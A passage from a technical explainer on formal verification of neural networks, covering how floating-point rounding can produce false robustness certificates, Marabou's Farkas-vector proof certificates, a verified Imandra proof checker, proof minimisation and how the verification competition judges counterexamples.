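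In single precision, Murray found no false certificate for any test image at the usual radii for these classifiers, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. Rounding is therefore probably a minor concern for an honestly trained network at ordinary radii, though a larger one in half precision.

The risk is greater if an attacker controls the weights. Murray altered the three classifiers to increase their rounding errors, by a factor of about a million for the digit classifier, while barely changing their behaviour in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network labelled differently. The search disproved 2.5% of certificates for the clothing classifier and 7.9% for the CIFAR-10 classifier,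 and it may have missed others.

Rounding can change the outputs by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant multiple of the distance bounds the change, and a larger L does not help. Murray keeps L for the ideal network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. An input receives a certificate only if the lead covers both effects.

The method handles fully connected networks and takes milliseconds per input. The stricter test removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error in advance against a double-precision run recovers most of the lost ones. In single precision, Murray's certifier was more than ten times faster than ERAN's GPU version. ERAN's version also accounts for rounding, but it lost most of its certificates on most of the models as a result.

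Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the proofs, but Rocq's check does not depend on who or what wrote them. Readers still have to trust the definitions and assumptions, which Murray audited. The certifier is a separate Python program and has no such proof.

Marabou users could adapt the idea by changing what the query counts as a violation. If the rounding error in the difference between two scores is at most D throughout the ball, the query can count an input as a violation whenever a rival label's score comes within D of the clean label's score. An UNSAT verdict then means that the label also stays the same in the running program. This guarantee requires a proven value for D and a correct UNSAT verdict.

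As another remedy, Jia and Rinard discuss restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers. The program can then round away small errors completely, so the running network computes the same function as the verified one. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values, are an extreme case. This restriction prevents the mismatch but requires a different kind of network.

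### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a separate program check an UNSAT verdict without repeating the search. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this option to Marabou. The certificate is a tree of the search's case splits. Each branching point records which ReLU Marabou split, and each leaf contains a short proof that the constraints in that case contradict one another. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases of its ReLU and that every leaf's proof is valid.

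For example, one split on the first ReLU of the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) rules out f ≥ 0.6. In the active case, f = x + 0.5 − 2h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(x). Adding h₂ ≥ x and h₂ ≥ 0 gives 2h₂ ≥ x, so f is at most 0.5, which contradicts f ≥ 0.6. A checker needs to know only which constraints to add and what to multiply each one by.

Those amounts form a Farkas vector, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. Marabou stores its linear constraints as equations equal to zero, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each variable. A Farkas vector has one multiplier per equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives a single equation, Σ c_i x_i = 0. The vector proves a contradiction if

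Σ c_i u(x_i) over the positive c_i + Σ c_i l(x_i) over the negative c_i < 0.

The left side is the largest value the bounds allow for Σ c_i x_i. If it is negative, the sum cannot be zero. A form of Farkas's lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

For the example, let k be a variable fixed at 0.5, and let a₁ and a₂ be the differences between each ReLU's output and input. The two leaves then need these multipliers:

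| Equation | Active leaf | Inactive leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + k − z₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| h₂ − x − a₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ − 2h₂ − f = 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the active leaf, x, z₁ and h₁ cancel, leaving

k + a₁ − h₂ − a₂ − f = 0.

The active phase sets the upper bound of a₁ to 0. Since h₂ and a₂ are at least 0 and f is at least 0.6, the left side is at most 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. In the inactive leaf, the combined equation is h₁ − 2h₂ − f = 0. Since h₁ is at most 0 there, the left side is at most −0.6 and cannot equal 0. One split and two vectors therefore prove the UNSAT verdict.

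Marabou obtains these vectors from simplex. When simplex shows that a variable cannot reach its permitted range, it does so with an equation that combines the original ones, and the multipliers in that combination give the proof.

Small rounding errors in the multipliers don't necessarily invalidate the proof. If the multipliers here are off by about 10⁻⁹, x, z₁ and h₁ no longer cancel exactly, but their ranges are narrow, so the leftover terms are tiny compared with the margin of 0.1. If the margin is very small, the checker may reject the certificate even though the verdict is right. A rejection therefore means that the proof failed, but it doesn't show that a counterexample exists.

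Some steps need more than a Farkas vector because they follow from the shape of the ReLU, not from the linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5, even if the previous upper bound on the input was 7. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, with a vector that proves the original bound (here, the bound on the output) and a separate rule for the ReLU.

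Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks. Recording proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than solving the query. Marabou produced valid proofs in almost all cases.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's built-in checker is much simpler than the solver, but it is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also have bugs and rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and system for proving that programs are correct. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

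The proof resembles the soundness argument for Reluplex. A valid Farkas vector at each leaf shows that the leaf has no solution, and splitting preserves every solution, so the original query has none.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two small networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that controls a robot. They kept only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which left out 17 of 293 collision proofs and 33 of 213 robot proofs. Both checkers accepted all the rest. The average times in seconds were:

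| Network | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Solving | Built-in checker | Imandra checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Checking in Imandra therefore took almost five times as long as finding the verdict, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the built-in check. Desmartin and colleagues attribute some of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and some to simple data structures that they could replace. They turned off the ReLU lemmas in Marabou for these tests, so the results do not show how the checker would perform on proofs that use them.

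Relying on an accepted certificate still means trusting that Imandra is sound and that the query describes the right network and property. Exact checking would expose a false UNSAT verdict like the one Zombori and colleagues provoked, because the violation exists in exact arithmetic and no valid proof can rule it out. It would not expose Murray's false certificates, because those were correct for the ideal network.

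### Making proofs smaller

A certificate can be very large because the tree can have exponentially many leaves. Each vector can also be long. An ACAS Xu query has 305 equations for the network's weights and biases and 300 for the differences between ReLU outputs and inputs, so a vector can have 605 entries. Marabou also records lemmas as it finds them, whether or not the proof ends up using them.

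*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, presented at a conference in January 2026, describes a method for removing unnecessary lemmas. In the active leaf of the example, h₂ has a negative coefficient in the combined equation, so the contradiction uses only its lower bound. Any lemma that reduced the upper bound of h₂ is irrelevant to this leaf. The method traces each bound the vector uses to the lemma that produced it, then does the same for the bounds used in that lemma's proof. It considers only earlier lemmas at each step, which prevents circular arguments.

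A lemma may be unnecessary even if the vector uses its bound, because the sum may remain negative with the older, weaker bound. The method therefore also looks for a smaller set of lemmas that is still enough. It does this whenever Marabou closes a leaf, so unused lemmas do not accumulate in memory during the search.

Across several collections of queries, the best version reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82% and the checking time by 30% to 88%. It increased Marabou's solving time by 7% to 20%. This is worthwhile for users who need to store proofs or check them with a slow verified checker. But the method does not remove leaves, so a search with millions of cases still produces a proof with millions of vectors.

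*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes replacing the network with a simpler, abstract one whose safety implies the safety of the original. The certificate combines a proof that the abstract network is safe with a proof that the abstraction is valid. The first proof can be much smaller than a direct proof for the original network if the abstract network needs fewer case splits. The work is preliminary, and the savings will depend on whether a simple enough network can still satisfy the property.

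### What Marabou cannot yet prove

Marabou can produce proofs with only some of its features. In their 2024 description of the tool, Wu and colleagues list parallel solving among the unsupported ones. Proof production also handles only activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which excludes sigmoid and tanh, and it does not use DeepPoly bounds. Users who want a proof have to do without these features, so the overhead can be much higher than the 5.7% measured on ACAS Xu.

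The certificates also do not cover preprocessing. If the preprocessor alone establishes that a query is UNSAT, Marabou produces no proof, as Desmartin and colleagues found for some of their queries. The same would happen in the example with threshold 0.6, which preprocessing alone settles.

Queries that Marabou passes to Gurobi presumably have no certificate either, since Marabou builds the vectors while its own simplex engine runs. The false transformer results of 2023 came from such queries, so the existing proof mode probably could not have detected them.

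### How the competition decides who is right

The competition does not require a proof for an UNSAT verdict, which normally counts as correct if no tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, the 2026 entrant that searches by sampling, can return UNSAT when its samples and optimisation runs suggest that no violation exists. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples, such as SoundnessBench, catch some false verdicts that would otherwise earn points.

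The organisers do check counterexamples, but rounding complicates the check. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that violated the query's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because relaxing constraints that have no solution may create one.

For the absolute-value network, two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The clean input is 0.2, and the label changes when the output reaches 0.5. With ε = 0.29995, the largest input in the ball is 0.49995, so the output never reaches 0.5 and the correct verdict is UNSAT. Now suppose the rules allow an error of 10⁻⁴ in the input. One tool can prove UNSAT for the original ball, while another, in effect checking a slightly larger ball, returns the input 0.5. That input changes the label and lies only 0.00005 outside the original ball, within the allowed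 error.

Since 2026, the input has had to meet the original specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the output with the original constraints. They then place the counterexample in one of three classes:

| Input | Output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the specification exactly | Meets it exactly | Correct, and disproves any UNSAT verdict |
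| Meets the specification exactly | Meets it only within 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but does not disprove an UNSAT verdict |
| Violates the specification | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

Under these rules, the input 0.5 is invalid. The input 0.49995 lies in the ball and gives an output only 0.00005 below the threshold, which puts it in the middle class. A tool that returns 0.49995 receives full points, and so does a tool that proves UNSAT. The organisers accept this because a tool may have found a genuine counterexample whose output falls just short of the threshold when ONNX Runtime rounds differently, but they no longer treat a borderline result as evidence against another tool's proof.

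The class the network assigns also depends on rounding, because ONNX Runtime uses floating-point arithmetic. Fixing the software version and hardware makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but an input very close to a decision boundary could still get a different label on another machine.
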